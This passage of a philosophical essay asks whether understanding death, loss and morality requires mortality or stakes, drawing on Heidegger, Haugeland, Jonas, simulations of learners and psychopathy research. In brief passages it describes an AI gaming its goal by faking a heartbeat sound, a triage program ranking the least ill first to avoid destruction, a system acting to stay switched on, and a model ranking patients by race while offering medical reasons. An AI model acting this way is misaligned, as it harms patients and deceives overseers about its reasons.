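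The story illustrates that being able to die isn't enough for this kind of understanding, since Ivan Ilyich had been mortal for some forty years before he felt that the syllogism applied to him. Many readers recognise themselves in him, though a story can't establish how people in general think about death. Whether being able to die is necessary for this understanding is a separate question.

In a footnote to *Being and Time* (1927), Martin Heidegger cites Tolstoy's *The Death of Ivan Ilyich* as a portrayal of what happens when the comfortable phrase "one dies" breaks down. People who say "one dies" treat death as something that happens to nobody in particular. Heidegger contrasts this with being-toward-death, which means living in light of death as one's own possibility, one that would end all the others. Ivan Ilyich's death is his own because nobody else can go through it for him, even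 though a colleague could take his place in court.

This sounds like support for the idea that only mortal beings can understand death, but it depends on what Heidegger meant by death. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland’s understanding*, follows John Haugeland in taking it to be the collapse of a whole way of living and making sense of things, as opposed to the biological end that people share with mosquitoes. Haugeland's example is a scientist whose discipline falls apart: who is she, professionally, once her speciality has died? On this reading, a being with an indestructible body could still face death in Heidegger's sense. (Lemelin doesn't conclude that language models can, because he thinks they have no way of life that could collapse.)

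Monsó objects to using Heidegger as the standard. Writers who deny that animals understand death sometimes require a grasp of "the possibility of the impossibility of one's being", which she points out is an educated adult's concept. Even adults fall short of it, because nobody can fully imagine the end of their own consciousness. A strict enough test would imply that people have no concept of death either, which she considers absurd.

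She argues that "Smith died" would mean the same even if some people were never going to die, and even if we were those people. Our lives would feel very different, she says, but we would still understand what had happened to Smith.

She adds that Smith's death would arguably be even more tragic in such a world. Someone in the example who sees why already grasps the death as a loss, even though they can't die themselves. So grasping death as a loss doesn't seem to require being able to die, at least when the death is someone else's.

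The word "fully" in the first premise can therefore be read in two ways. If fully understanding death includes knowing what it is like to face one's own, then an immortal person lacks that understanding, as does a program that will never end, and the other premises aren't needed. If it means understanding why a death is a loss to someone, the argument still needs the other premises. The second reading is more interesting, and it is the one that matters to the daughter in the triage case.

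Epicurus would have rejected even this version. He held that death is no loss to the person who dies, because while we exist death isn't there, and once it is there we don't exist. If he was right, the premise treats a mistake as part of fully understanding death. A common reply, which Thomas Nagel gave in 1970, is that a loss doesn't have to be felt. Death was bad for the woman in the second bed because she would otherwise have had perhaps twenty more years, many of them with her daughter. On Nagel's account, an animal can also lose years of life without any idea of what it has lost.

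A program could easily estimate the twenty years. Haugeland's question is whether it could see why they are something to lose.

### Giving a damn

Haugeland wrote in 1979 that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." He was arguing about language and used short texts as examples. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes on his essay, reproduces several of them, including a fable from Aesop. A farmer's son accidentally steps on a snake, which bites and kills him. The farmer cuts off the snake's tail with an axe, and the snake bites his animals until he is nearly ruined. He then brings the snake sweets and suggests that, now they are even, they forget the matter and be friends. The snake refuses the gifts, saying that the farmer will never forget his dead son and that it will never forget its tail.

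A program could follow how the farmer weighs the losses, with a son on one side and a tail and some livestock on the other. But to understand why the snake is right, a reader has to see that nothing could make up for the loss of a son. Haugeland thought that readers see this by drawing on their own lives, since they too have things they couldn't bear to lose. He wrote that only a being that cares about who it is can care about "life or death", and that only such a being can read.

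When Haugeland wrote this, computers failed at much easier texts. One of his examples was "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet," where the reader has to know that the raincoat was wet, not the bathtub. Lemelin reports that ChatGPT gets this right and can explain why, and thinks that today's language models meet all of Haugeland's conditions for understanding language except caring. A model can presumably explain the fable too, but this would prove little, because it could draw on the many explanations of Aesop that people have already written.

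Lemelin therefore defends Haugeland without relying on what machines fail to do. He holds a view he calls transformative, on which caring changes what the other abilities are. On this view, a program that explains the fable and a reader who understands it are exercising different abilities that happen to produce similar sentences. He rejects what he calls the additive view, on which caring is an extra component that someone could add to a system that already handles language well.

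It is hard to see what evidence could count for or against this view. If similar results are never a sign of similar abilities, then a program's answers, right or wrong, can't show whether it understands. Birds and aeroplanes both fly, though only birds flap their wings. Lemelin denies that understanding can likewise be achieved in different ways. The comparison still seems a reasonable starting point unless someone can say what a reader who cares can do with the fable that a merely careful reader can't.

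The paper *Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* (1990) argues that Haugeland hasn't shown that understanding people's involvement in their own lives requires simulating the processes behind it. It also argues that, even if simulation were required, a system could simulate that involvement without having any. Ordinary life provides examples of both. A doctor can understand, without simulating the fear, why a patient with a phobia won't get into a lift. An actor whose own children are safe can find out what a bereaved father would say by playing one.

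But the doctor is afraid of something, and the actor would be distraught if his children died. Perhaps both draw on what matters to them. Their examples show that one can understand a person without having the same thing at stake, but they leave open whether a being with nothing at stake could understand that person too. No healthy person's example could settle this, since every healthy person cares about something.

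The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient, Elliot, who still did well on intelligence tests after surgery for a brain tumour and could say what people ought to do in difficult social situations, but made one ruinous decision after another in his own life. When he looked at pictures of burning houses and people about to drown, he remarked that such things used to upset him and no longer did. This suggests that a person can still understand loss after they stop caring about it. However, Elliot had cared for most of his life, and may have been relying on what he learned then. His bad decisions also suggest that caring helps people make decisions in ways that knowledge alone doesn't.

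In *Who cares about a computation?*, the mathematician David Spivak (2026) imagines a computer in charge of a patient and told that success means detecting a heartbeat. Unless another instruction rules it out, the computer might install a device that plays the sound of a heartbeat while the patient dies. Someone who cared for the patient would realise that the measurement no longer had anything to do with him and run to see how he was. According to Spivak, caring makes a person answerable to the patient's actual condition, and no list of instructions can fully cover that.

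It is a good example, but it doesn't show that the computer needs stakes of its own. Hospital managers have plenty at stake, and some still meet a waiting-time target by changing when the clock starts, because they don't care enough about the patients. A program with a good model of the patient and of why the staff wanted to hear a heartbeat might reject the sound device without caring about anything.

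Shakeri (2026) makes a similar but broader claim in *The Metaphysics We Train*, that machine-learning systems can't question the goals they optimise because they lack what Heidegger called "care". Heidegger used the word for the way a person's own being is always an issue for that person. A program can be 60 percent confident in one interpretation of a situation and 40 percent in another, but on this view it can't recognise that the situation calls for a commitment. Shakeri offers this as an interpretation of the technology and doesn't claim to have proved it. The triage case calls for a commitment because there is only one ventilator, and the program does in a sense commit itself when it ranks the patients. Shakeri would presumably answer that the program loses nothing by doing so. That seems true of present programs, but it only repeats that they have no stakes and doesn't explain why understanding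 requires stakes.

The premise that only a being with something to lose can understand loss is therefore plausible but unproven. People come to understand loss that way, since they all start with things they don't want to lose. But as with grief, there might be another way to understand it.

### Bodies that have to keep going

In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), Hans Jonas, a former student of Heidegger's, gave the best-known argument that having stakes depends on being able to fail. He started from metabolism. A stone goes on existing by keeping the same matter, which takes no effort, but an organism has to keep replacing its matter by taking in food, building itself out of it and getting rid of the waste, or it dies. Jonas thought that things first come to matter to anyone through this need to keep oneself in existence. Sugar is good for a bacterium in a way that nothing is good for a stone.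 He denied that the self-guiding machines of his time had purposes of their own. A torpedo that steers towards a ship serves the purposes of the people who launched it and needs nothing for itself.

Something can cease to exist without having anything at stake. A candle flame, like an organism, lasts only as long as it takes in new matter, yet nothing is at stake for the flame. Jonas could reply that the flame does nothing to keep itself going, while a bacterium swims towards sugar. But an oak tree regulates itself too. Drought is bad for the oak, so it has something to lose, but presumably it doesn't mind. The argument about grasping loss needs stakes that a being minds about, as the farmer in Aesop does. Metabolism could be at most part of what having such stakes requires.

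A being may not need to be mortal for things to go well or badly for it. A woman who couldn't die could still get toothache, fall in love and lose her friends. Some philosophers doubt that things would continue to matter to her. Bernard Williams discussed Elina Makropulos, a character in a play who has stayed 42 for three hundred years by taking an elixir. She has become cold and indifferent, and she finally refuses another dose. Williams argued that any endless life would end up like this, because a person would run out of desires that give her a reason to go on. Even if he was right, Elina had a great deal at stake before she ran out of desires, and her boredom is itself bad for her.

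Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), asks what would happen if you knew that you would live out a normal life but that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. He expects that many people would lose interest in much of what they do, such as looking for a cure for cancer. Their own lives would be just as long as before, so what they had lost would lie outside their own existence. (Scheffler also thinks that immortal beings would hardly value things as we do, because so much of valuing consists in deciding what to do with limited time.)

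A defender of Jonas could say that the immortal woman inherited her cares from mortal ancestors. Toothache hurts because animals that ignored injuries tended to die. Spivak similarly describes bodies as a record of who died and who thrived, and says that feelings are hard to override because organisms that could easily override them didn't last. But then having stakes would require only a history of failures, not the possibility of failing now. This weaker requirement raises the question of whether a program could inherit anything similar from the writings of mortal people.

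One could build a machine that is itself vulnerable instead of relying on inheritance. Kingson Man and Damasio suggested this in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and so on within survivable limits, and Damasio has long argued that feelings are how a mind registers how well this is going. Most robots have hard bodies with little of this kind to register. Man and Damasio proposed making robots from soft materials that can tear and contain many sensors, so that a robot would have to detect strain and damage and act to stay intact. They thought such a robot might develop something like feelings and have goals of its own, but they had not built a robot that felt anything.

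Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin had already published a formula in 2014 that shows how self-maintenance could guide learning. In a simple version with two bodily quantities, the robot's total need is

$$D = \sqrt{(h_1^* - h_1)^2 + (h_2^* - h_2)^2}$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the current values and $h_1^*$ and $h_2^*$ are the targets. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces $D$. Suppose the robot's battery should be at 80 percent and is at 50, and its motor should be at 30 degrees and is at 70. The differences are 30 and 40, so $D = \sqrt{900 + 1600} = 50$ (treating a percentage point and a degree as equally important). If the robot rests until the motor has cooled to 30 degrees and the battery stays at 50 percent, then $D$ falls to 30 and the reward is 20.

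A programmer could change the robot's battery target from 80 to 10, and the robot would then earn rewards for running itself down, so it's unclear whether the target gives the robot stakes. Nobody can change a person's need for oxygen this way. Man and Damasio's soft materials have a similar advantage over numbers in a program. The programmer could still change the robot's targets, but not the force at which its skin tears. Some things would therefore harm the robot whatever its targets were, though this doesn't show that the robot would mind.

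The neuroscientist Anil Seth would probably say that a robot that looks after its battery has nothing at stake. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he argues that consciousness is likely to depend on being alive. On his theory, the brain constantly predicts the signals it receives, and its most basic predictions are about the state of the body, which it has to regulate to stay alive. Emotions and the sense of being a self arise from this regulation. Staying alive also involves single cells, which continually rebuild themselves, so the brain's software can't be cleanly separated from its hardware. The robot maintains itself only at the level of the whole machine. Seth is writing about consciousness, not stakes, and he presents his view as plausible rather than proven. But if nothing can matter to a being that feels nothing, and only living things can feel,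 then only living things can have the kind of stakes the argument requires.

Functionalists can answer that Jonas and Seth are describing an organisation that a machine might share, since taking in energy and repairing damage don't have to involve carbon. Seth might partly agree, since a machine that really did all this down to its smallest parts might count as alive. Harris, in *The “Life” of the Mind*, asks whether there could be creatures who know that they have minds but aren't biologically alive. All the creatures we know of that know they have minds are alive, but both sides would expect that, because evolution produced all of them.

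A functionalist can also argue that what keeps a mind going needn't be part of what makes things matter to it. Suppose machines gradually took over everything the woman in the second bed had to do to stay alive, including breathing and cleaning and pumping her blood, and they never broke down. Her daughter would matter to her as much as before. Seth can reply that her brain cells are still rebuilding themselves. To test whether this makes the difference, someone would have to replace the cells with parts that send the same signals without metabolism, then ask her whether she still cared. She would say yes, because the parts would send the same signals to her mouth, and the two sides would disagree about whether to believe her.

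### What would count as a program's death

Disks break and companies delete software, so it sounds odd to say that computers have no existence that can fail. People say it because programs have copies. Whether a copy saves a program from death depends on what would count as its death, and a language model could end in several ways. One standard is Monsó's minimal concept of death, which requires the loss of functions to be permanent.

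A model works from the text of a conversation so far, so if the company keeps that text, a user can close the conversation and continue it a year later as though no time had passed. Closing it is then more like a pause than a death. If someone deletes the text, that conversation is gone for good, though the model can still start another.

Someone can also end a process, which is one run of the program on a particular machine. This stops everything the program was doing, but starting it again from the same file restores all its abilities. The loss is therefore reversible, except perhaps for whatever the program hadn't saved.

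Finally, someone can erase the model's weights. If there were no other copy, the abilities would be gone, and training a new model on the same texts wouldn't normally produce the same weights, because training involves chance. This comes closest to satisfying the definition, and backups make it unlikely. If each of $n$ copies has a probability $p$ of being lost in a given year, independently of the others, then the probability of losing all of them is

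$$p^n$$

With $p = 0.05$, a single copy has a 1 in 20 chance of disappearing within the year, and the chance that three independent copies all disappear is $0.05^3 = 0.000125$, or 1 in 8,000. But in the most likely case the losses are not independent, because a company that decides to get rid of a model can delete all its copies in one afternoon. If the company has published the weights, though, thousands of strangers may have copies, and nobody could find them all.

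So most programs do have an existence that can fail. Liu (2026), in *Time Without Death*, argues that this isn't the right sort of failure, and proposes a test of resettability. Under this test, a being isn't mortal in the way people are if someone outside the system could reset its death, roll it back or avoid it by making a copy. Nobody can do this for a person. Doctors could have saved the woman in the second bed that night by giving her the ventilator, but she would still have died eventually.

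The test does capture a difference between people and programs, but it is less clear that this difference affects understanding. If someone invented a way to restore people from backups tomorrow, those who had already buried their parents would still understand what had happened. Liu acknowledges that no experiment on behaviour could settle whether human mortality is anything deeper than the fact that nobody happens to be able to exempt us from death.

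Being copied also might not save the original. Derek Parfit imagined a machine that makes an exact replica of him on Mars but damages the original's heart, so that he will die on Earth within days. The replica promises to look after his children and finish his book. Parfit came to believe that dying while his replica lives on is about as good as surviving. Many people would still be terrified. If their fear is justified, a program might lose something when a particular process ends, even if an identical one is still running.

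In an organism, metabolism marks out the thing that is trying to stay alive. A program has no comparable boundary, and it could equally well be the file, the process or the conversation. The natural way to choose would be to ask which of these endings the program itself would mind, but that assumes that it minds something. (A system that acts to stay switched on doesn't thereby show that it grasps death, since staying on helps with almost any task.)

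Engineers could also build programs that cannot be reset. *Mortal Machines* (2025), a short workshop paper, treats death and forgetting in artificial agents as design choices with ethical consequences. Geoffrey Hinton suggested in 2022 that computers might use far less energy if what they learned depended on the quirks of the hardware they ran on. He called this mortal computation because the knowledge would be useless on any other machine and would be lost when the hardware failed. An essay in Epoché Magazine (2023) argues that building more finitude into AI models might eventually make computers give a damn. So the claim that computers have no existence that can fail describes, at best, how people usually build them.

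### Learners that could and couldn't be copied

Liu also ran simulations to test whether irreversible loss changes what a machine does. The learners were much simpler programs than language models. They try out actions, receive numerical rewards and come to prefer the actions that earned higher rewards. In the experiment closest to the present question, a learner saw others leave something for their successors before dying, and saw the successors benefit. It then had to decide whether to make itself worse off to provide for its own successor. In one condition the learner could be copied, and in the other its loss was irreversible.

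Both groups learned the pattern equally well, scoring about 0.9 on a measure that required no sacrifice. But the learners whose loss was irreversible provided for their successors at a rate of about 0.95, compared with about 0.05 for those that could be copied. The difference remained when Liu removed the cues that the situation involved death, which suggests that the learners weren't just imitating what they had seen.

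Liu concludes that machines can learn the "grammar" of finitude from others, but that it has no binding force on them unless their own end is inescapable. He compares this with a child at a grandparent's funeral, who learns how people behave around death. What she learns has binding force on her because she will die too. Ivan Ilyich fits this comparison poorly, because his end had always been inescapable and he had presumably been to funerals, yet none of it had any binding force on him until he fell ill.

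A simpler explanation of the result is also available. Let $b$ be the benefit of providing for a successor if the learner's knowledge would otherwise disappear, $c$ the cost, and $q$ the chance that it would disappear. Providing is worthwhile when

$$qb > c$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $b$ is 10 and $c$ is 1. Providing then gains 9 on balance if loss is certain ($q$ = 1), and loses 1 if a copy will preserve everything anyway ($q$ = 0). Someone who backs up her photographs only when they aren't already stored elsewhere is following the same rule, and she needn't be thinking about death.

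A simulation like this can show that a mechanism is enough to produce a pattern under the designer's rules, but not that the same mechanism operates in people or that the learners grasp anything as a loss. Liu says much the same, and stresses that the experiments measure behaviour, not experience.

The choice of rules can strongly affect the result. In another of Liu's experiments, newcomers learned only from records left by earlier learners. They scored about 0.93 where skills were lost when their owners died, and about 0.50, no better than chance, where skills were passed on by copying. But Liu had set the learners in the copying condition to leave no records, since they had no need to. When leaving records was a trait that could evolve but carried a penalty, it mostly did not evolve, even where loss was irreversible.

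Liu's inference from the 0.95 faces a further difficulty, because all the learners ran in a simulation that Liu could stop, restore and run again. By the resettability test, even the learners that supposedly faced irreversible loss were not mortal in the way people are, yet they still provided for their successors. Their behaviour therefore changed because of how loss worked within the task, and Liu's ability to undo that loss from outside made no difference. Liu could reply that the condition only represents real mortality, but then the experiment gives no reason to think that real mortality would affect behaviour any more than a convincing simulation of it does.

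Liu also tested a current language model in a game where two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. When the model was told which round would be last, it largely stopped cooperating near the end, an effect of about 0.89. When Liu removed the game's name and gave the moves neutral labels, the effect fell to exactly zero. There were only three runs, but the result suggests that the model had recognised a well-known game and was playing it the way people describe, without working out what an ending meant for its choices. A model that writes movingly about someone's last days may likewise have recognised a familiar kind of text.

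Suppose the hospital acts on the argument and gives its triage program an existence that could fail. It keeps no backups and announces that it will destroy the program if too many of the patients the program ranks first die. Developers train the program on many simulated epidemics under the same rule. Liu's results suggest that this would change how the program ranks patients, but not that it would mind being destroyed or better understand what the daughter has lost. It might just learn to rank the least ill patients first, because they are the least likely to die.

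## Moral understanding and moral concern

A program that put the least ill patients first in order to avoid being destroyed would sometimes rank two patients correctly. A good doctor would rank them the same way in those cases, but most people would say that she understood something about the decision that the program didn't, and cared about something it didn't. Moral understanding is grasping why an act is right or wrong, not just knowing that it is. Moral concern is being moved by what happens to others for their sake. A being might have either without the other.

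### Knowing that killing is wrong, and grasping why

Most six-year-olds know that killing is wrong. Suppose a boy also knows why, because his mother has told him that killing takes away the rest of someone's life. He trusts her, and she is right. He can repeat this reason, but if someone asks him whether it would be wrong to walk past a man drowning in a pond, he may not realize that it is relevant.

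Hills (2009), in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, spells out what he lacks as a set of abilities. Let $p$ be a moral claim and $q$ the reason why it is true, and let $p'$ and $q'$ be a similar claim and its reason. Someone who understands why $p$ is true can

1. follow another person's explanation of it,
2. explain it in her own words,
3. conclude that $p$ from $q$,
4. conclude that $p'$ from $q'$,
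5. give $q$ as the explanation when told that $p$, and
6. give $q'$ as the explanation when told that $p'$.

In the triage case, let $p$ be "the man in the first bed should get the ventilator". The reason $q$ is that he would probably survive with it, the woman probably wouldn't, and both will die without it. (This assumes that saving the most lives is the right aim. Nobody can understand why a false claim is true.)

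For the similar case, suppose the man has a 90 percent chance of surviving with the ventilator and an 80 percent chance without it, while the woman has a 50 percent chance with it and none without it. The expected number of survivors is

$$0.9 + 0 = 0.9 \text{ if he gets it, and } 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 \text{ if she does.}$$

So $p'$ is that the woman should get it, even though the man would have the better chance on it, and $q'$ is that it makes far more difference to her.

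One test is whether the program can follow an explanation. A doctor might type in that what matters is the difference the ventilator makes. A language model would almost certainly reply that this makes sense, but that reply proves very little. It would be better evidence if the program's rankings then changed in cases like the second one and stayed the same elsewhere. A spreadsheet fails this test because it can't take in an explanation at all.

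In the letter to the daughter, the program explains things in its own words, and does it well. "In its own words" is meant to exclude parroting, though the phrase is a little odd for a system trained on other people's words. A program that could make the same point to the daughter, to a seven-year-old and to a lawyer would seem to meet the requirement. The experiments on potemkin understanding give reason not to infer the other abilities from this one.

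Given the facts about both patients, choosing the man for the ventilator only requires ranking them, which a spreadsheet can do. The changed case is harder. A program that ranks patients by their chance of surviving on the ventilator will wrongly put the man first again. One that calculates how much the ventilator improves each patient's chance will get this case right, but it may fail on another, such as one where staff would have to disconnect a patient already using the machine. There is no fixed list of similar cases, so a program can be better or worse at judging them, as people can.

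Next, someone tells the program that the man should get the ventilator and asks why. The program could answer correctly even if it had ranked the patients for other reasons. The GPT-5 chat model that favoured some invented patients because of race and status could presumably have given a medical reason for any one of its choices. Hills's condition concerns why the claim is true, not what led the program to make it, so a program could meet the condition and still rank people for bad reasons.

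Finally, someone tells the program that the woman should get the ventilator in the changed case, and the program has to give a different explanation. A program that had learned to write "had the better chance of survival" under every decision would write something false here.

Nothing on this list excludes machines in principle, though some philosophers would say that is because the list is incomplete. Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's account can't explain why a person's own experience matters so much to it. A nurse who has lost her father might see at once that sending the daughter four correct paragraphs at five in the morning would be cruel, but be unable to say why. As with grief, though, experience may be only one of the ways a person can come to see this.

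The two accounts also differ over what a model could learn from text. Hills thinks one person can't give another moral understanding, because the boy has to work out for himself how his mother's reason applies to the drowning man. On that view, a model wouldn't understand why killing is wrong merely because its training text contained a million good explanations. It might still work out the connections itself, as the clock network did when it replaced its memorised sums with a rule. Sliwa thinks the mother just knows more than the boy, for instance that killing would be wrong even if it were legal. If that is the only difference between them, a model could gain moral understanding by being told enough.

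Hills's list also doesn't require someone to act on their moral judgments. A man could have all six abilities with regard to killing and still not treat its wrongness as a reason not to kill.

### Psychopaths and the rules

People with psychopathy usually reason normally and can say what their society forbids, but they often do it anyway and show no guilt. They are the obvious candidates for moral understanding without moral concern. To test whether they have that understanding, psychologists have mostly used a task designed for children.

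The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* traces the task to Elliot Turiel, who in the 1970s set out to show that young children distinguish between kinds of rules. A child hears about someone who hits a classmate or wears pyjamas to school. The experimenter asks whether this was wrong and why, and whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it or if it happened at another school. By their fourth birthday, most children say that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says, because it hurts, but that wearing pyjamas is wrong only where there is a rule against it.

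In 1995 James Blair tested whether ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders, all in custody and charged with murder or manslaughter, distinguished moral from conventional transgressions. *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders* (Dolan and Fullam, 2010) lists the eight stories he used. In the four moral stories, a child hits another child, knocks another child over, smashes the school piano or takes someone's bag. In the four conventional stories, a boy wears a skirt, two children talk in class, a child walks out of the room without permission, and a child turns his back on the teacher. The non-psychopathic offenders answered much as other adults do. The psychopathic offenders treated both kinds of story alike and were less likely to mention the victim's welfare.

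But Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, points out that the mistake went in an odd direction. A man who thinks that hitting is wrong only because of the rules should say that it's fine once the teacher allows it. Blair's psychopaths instead tended to say that even talking in class would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Blair suggested that they were hoping for early release and wanted to seem reformed. Their answers could equally mean that they saw every rule as a moral rule.

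Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to stop prisoners from condemning every act just to seem reformed. They told 109 prisoners, who varied in how psychopathic they were, that half of the acts on a list were wrong whatever the rules said, and asked them to pick out that half. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they did, and the researchers concluded that there isn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

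Why do the results conflict? Levy argues that the second study changed the question as well as the incentive. Blair asked for the prisoners' own opinions, while the later study asked what normal people would think, and an anthropologist can answer that sort of question about a community without sharing any of its views. Telling the prisoners how many acts belonged in each group also made the task easier. If there were eight acts, as in Blair's study, someone could sort them freely in $2^8 = 256$ ways, but only

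$$\binom{8}{4} = \frac{8 \times 7 \times 6 \times 5}{4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1} = 70$$

of these put four in each group. A prisoner who was sure about the four classroom rules would also get the other four right by elimination. According to Levy, intelligence explained 54 percent of the variation in the prisoners' answers, which is what one would expect if the task measured how well they had picked up other people's use of words. The emotional part of the psychopathy checklist did predict worse performance, even though the total score didn't.

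So both results could be correct. Blair's could also be a fluke, since ten people is a very small group. Dolan and Fullam used his stories with 115 boys in custody or secure care in the north-west of England and got a result between the two. Under the ordinary rules, boys with high, medium and low psychopathy scores distinguished equally well between the two kinds of story. When the boys had to imagine that the teacher allowed the act, those with high scores distinguished less well than those with medium scores.

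It is also doubtful that the task measures moral judgement. Levy gives the examples of parking across a motorway entrance at rush hour, which is arguably worse than pinching a stranger, and of boxers, who can give each other permission to punch. Passing the task would therefore be only weak evidence that a hospital program knew what makes an act wrong.

Other studies compare what people judge with what they would do. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students answered "Is it acceptable to…?" and "Would you…?" questions about moral dilemmas. Those with more psychopathic traits more often said they would act for the greater good, typically by harming someone, but they were no more likely to call the act acceptable. The difference was mainly associated with traits involving a lack of emotion. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about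 Causing Fear and Physical Harm* adds that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, so they can miss a problem with judgements about causing distress.

Some evidence suggests that people with more psychopathic traits differ from others in their moral judgments as well as in what they would do. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review, describes an experiment in which some participants gave their own verdicts on moral dilemmas and others gave what they thought society's would be. It suggests that people with more psychopathic traits differ both in their own standards and in what they think society's are. In *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011) asked 222 male offenders how far they supported values such as preventing harm, fairness and respect for authority. Levy reports that in studies of this type, psychopaths score lower on harm and fairness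 but at or near normal levels on authority, loyalty and purity.

Psychopaths probably know fairly well which acts other people call wrong. It is less clear whether they think so themselves, and this is partly a philosophical question. Internalists hold that a moral judgement motivates by itself, so a man who says that killing is wrong and is quite unmoved by this must mean only that people call it wrong. Externalists think that he can judge sincerely and just lack the desire that would move him. (Whether anyone should blame him is a further question.)

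The prisoners who had to say what normal people think had a task similar to a language model's in training, which is to predict what people will write. A model trained on enough text should be excellent at saying what people call wrong, whether or not it has any standards of its own. An externalist could say that such a model understands morality but lacks moral concern, while an internalist would say that it isn't making moral judgements at all unless they motivate it.

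Concern without much understanding is more familiar. A toddler who sees his father crying may bring him a favourite blanket. The boy doesn't know what is wrong, and his father doesn't need the blanket, but he is clearly concerned.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argue that something is missing even when a machine's choices match a good person's exactly. They were writing about weapons, and their argument goes roughly like this:

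1. A decision to kill is morally worse in one respect if whoever makes it doesn't make it for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason takes certain states of mind. On one theory these are a belief and a desire, and on another the agent has to take some fact to count in favour of the act.
3. Machines can't have these states of mind.
4. So a machine's decision to kill is always worse in that respect.

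To support the premise about right reasons, Purves and colleagues imagine a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. That group's country invades his, so he joins the army and fights for a just cause, never breaking the rules about whom he may shoot. Most people would still think something was wrong with his killing. However, the racist has a bad reason, while a machine might have no reason at all. Purves and colleagues also discuss a closer comparison, a soldier who is indifferent to the people he kills. Part of the worry about him is surely that he might stop obeying the rules one day, but the argument needs something to be wrong with his killing even if he never would.

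There is probably something to the premise that such decisions should be made for the right reasons. If a doctor ranked the two patients correctly but only wanted to get home early, the daughter would have reason to complain. A pharmacist's scale doesn't act for the right reasons either, but no one thinks worse of the dose it measures, because the pharmacist has those reasons. So it matters who is deciding. If the hospital adopted its policy to save lives and the program only applies it, people have already supplied the right reasons. The premise is stronger if the program really takes over the decision.

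The conclusion is also limited, because a decision can be worse in one respect and better overall. A weapon or triage program that made far fewer mistakes than people do might still be preferable.

Most of the disagreement is over whether machines can have the required states of mind. Functionalists see no obstacle in principle. On their approach, a system acts for a reason if that reason makes the difference to its choice. Write the program's choice as $f(b, z)$, where $b$ is how much each patient stands to benefit and $z$ is everything that shouldn't count, such as race. The choice should depend on $b$, and for any two values $z_1$ and $z_2$,

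$$f(b, z_1) = f(b, z_2).$$

The GPT-5 chat model failed this test, because its choices changed with race and status.

Passing the test isn't enough, because a thermostat would pass it, and a thermostat doesn't act for the reason that the room is cold. A surgeon who takes great care only because she is afraid of lawsuits would also respond to her patients' welfare nearly all the time. To tell her apart from a devoted surgeon, we would have to see how she treats a patient who has no relatives and would never find out about a mistake. Defenders of the functional view can therefore require that a system keep responding to the right reasons in unfamiliar cases, including ones where it has nothing to gain. Purves and colleagues could answer that a machine might meet this requirement without *taking* anything to be a reason. But it is hard to see what "taking" adds unless it is some kind of experience,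 in which case the argument is about consciousness.

The same problem appears in a distinction that goes back to Immanuel Kant. A shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price to protect his reputation acts in accordance with honesty, while one who does it because it is honest acts *from* honesty. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that a machine without feelings could act from honesty. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought that a person has two moral powers, a conception of what is good in life and a sense of justice. The sense of justice includes the ability to act from fair principles, not only to apply them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar hold that neither power requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad.

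They don't think any present system has these powers, and they expect that developers would have to build them in deliberately. They also think the powers have to last, since Rawls attributes them to people over a complete life. This seems important for the triage program. If it starts afresh with every pair of patients, it can apply a principle each time, but it is strange to say that it holds one. A doctor, by contrast, can remember that she bent the rules for a friend last month and resolve not to do so again.

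Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, proposes three conditions for saying that a machine has an ethics of its own. It must work out moral principles for itself, intend to act on them, and revise them when it finds they conflict. The conditions don't include having feelings, though Lu leaves open whether full moral responsibility would require them. Lu also compares two game-playing programs. When Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people explained the win by its enormous searches and the rules its designers had given it. AlphaGo found Go moves that professional players went on to study and copy, so it became natural to say the insight was AlphaGo's own.

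The comparison with AlphaGo is less helpful than it looks, because AlphaGo discovered new ways to win but its designers had decided that it should try to win. In ethics, people disagree about the aims themselves. A surprising move in Go can also be judged by whether it helps win the game. If a triage program produced a surprising moral principle, the hospital would have no score to check it by and might reasonably treat it as a fault.

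Lu also says that current language models can't reason morally, because they produce judgements by predicting the next token and don't derive principles of their own. That may turn out to be true, but Millière and Buckner's warning about training implies that it doesn't follow from how the models were trained. Children also get most of their principles from other people at first.

### How language models do on moral questions

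People like the way language models explain moral judgements. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on 50 dilemmas that readers had sent to The Ethicist, his advice column in *The New York Times*. On average, the 900 Americans who rated the advice found GPT-4o's slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. In an earlier part of the study, 501 people preferred the explanations of an older model, GPT-3.5, to those of ordinary Americans.

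This is evidence about only one of the abilities Hills describes, explaining a judgement in one's own words. Even for that ability, it isn't very strong evidence, because people were rating how good the advice seemed to them, and the daughter might rate the program's letter highly too.

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave several models 22 dilemmas and compared their answers with those of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. They also had a stronger bias towards doing nothing (omission bias) when breaking a moral rule would do more good than keeping it.

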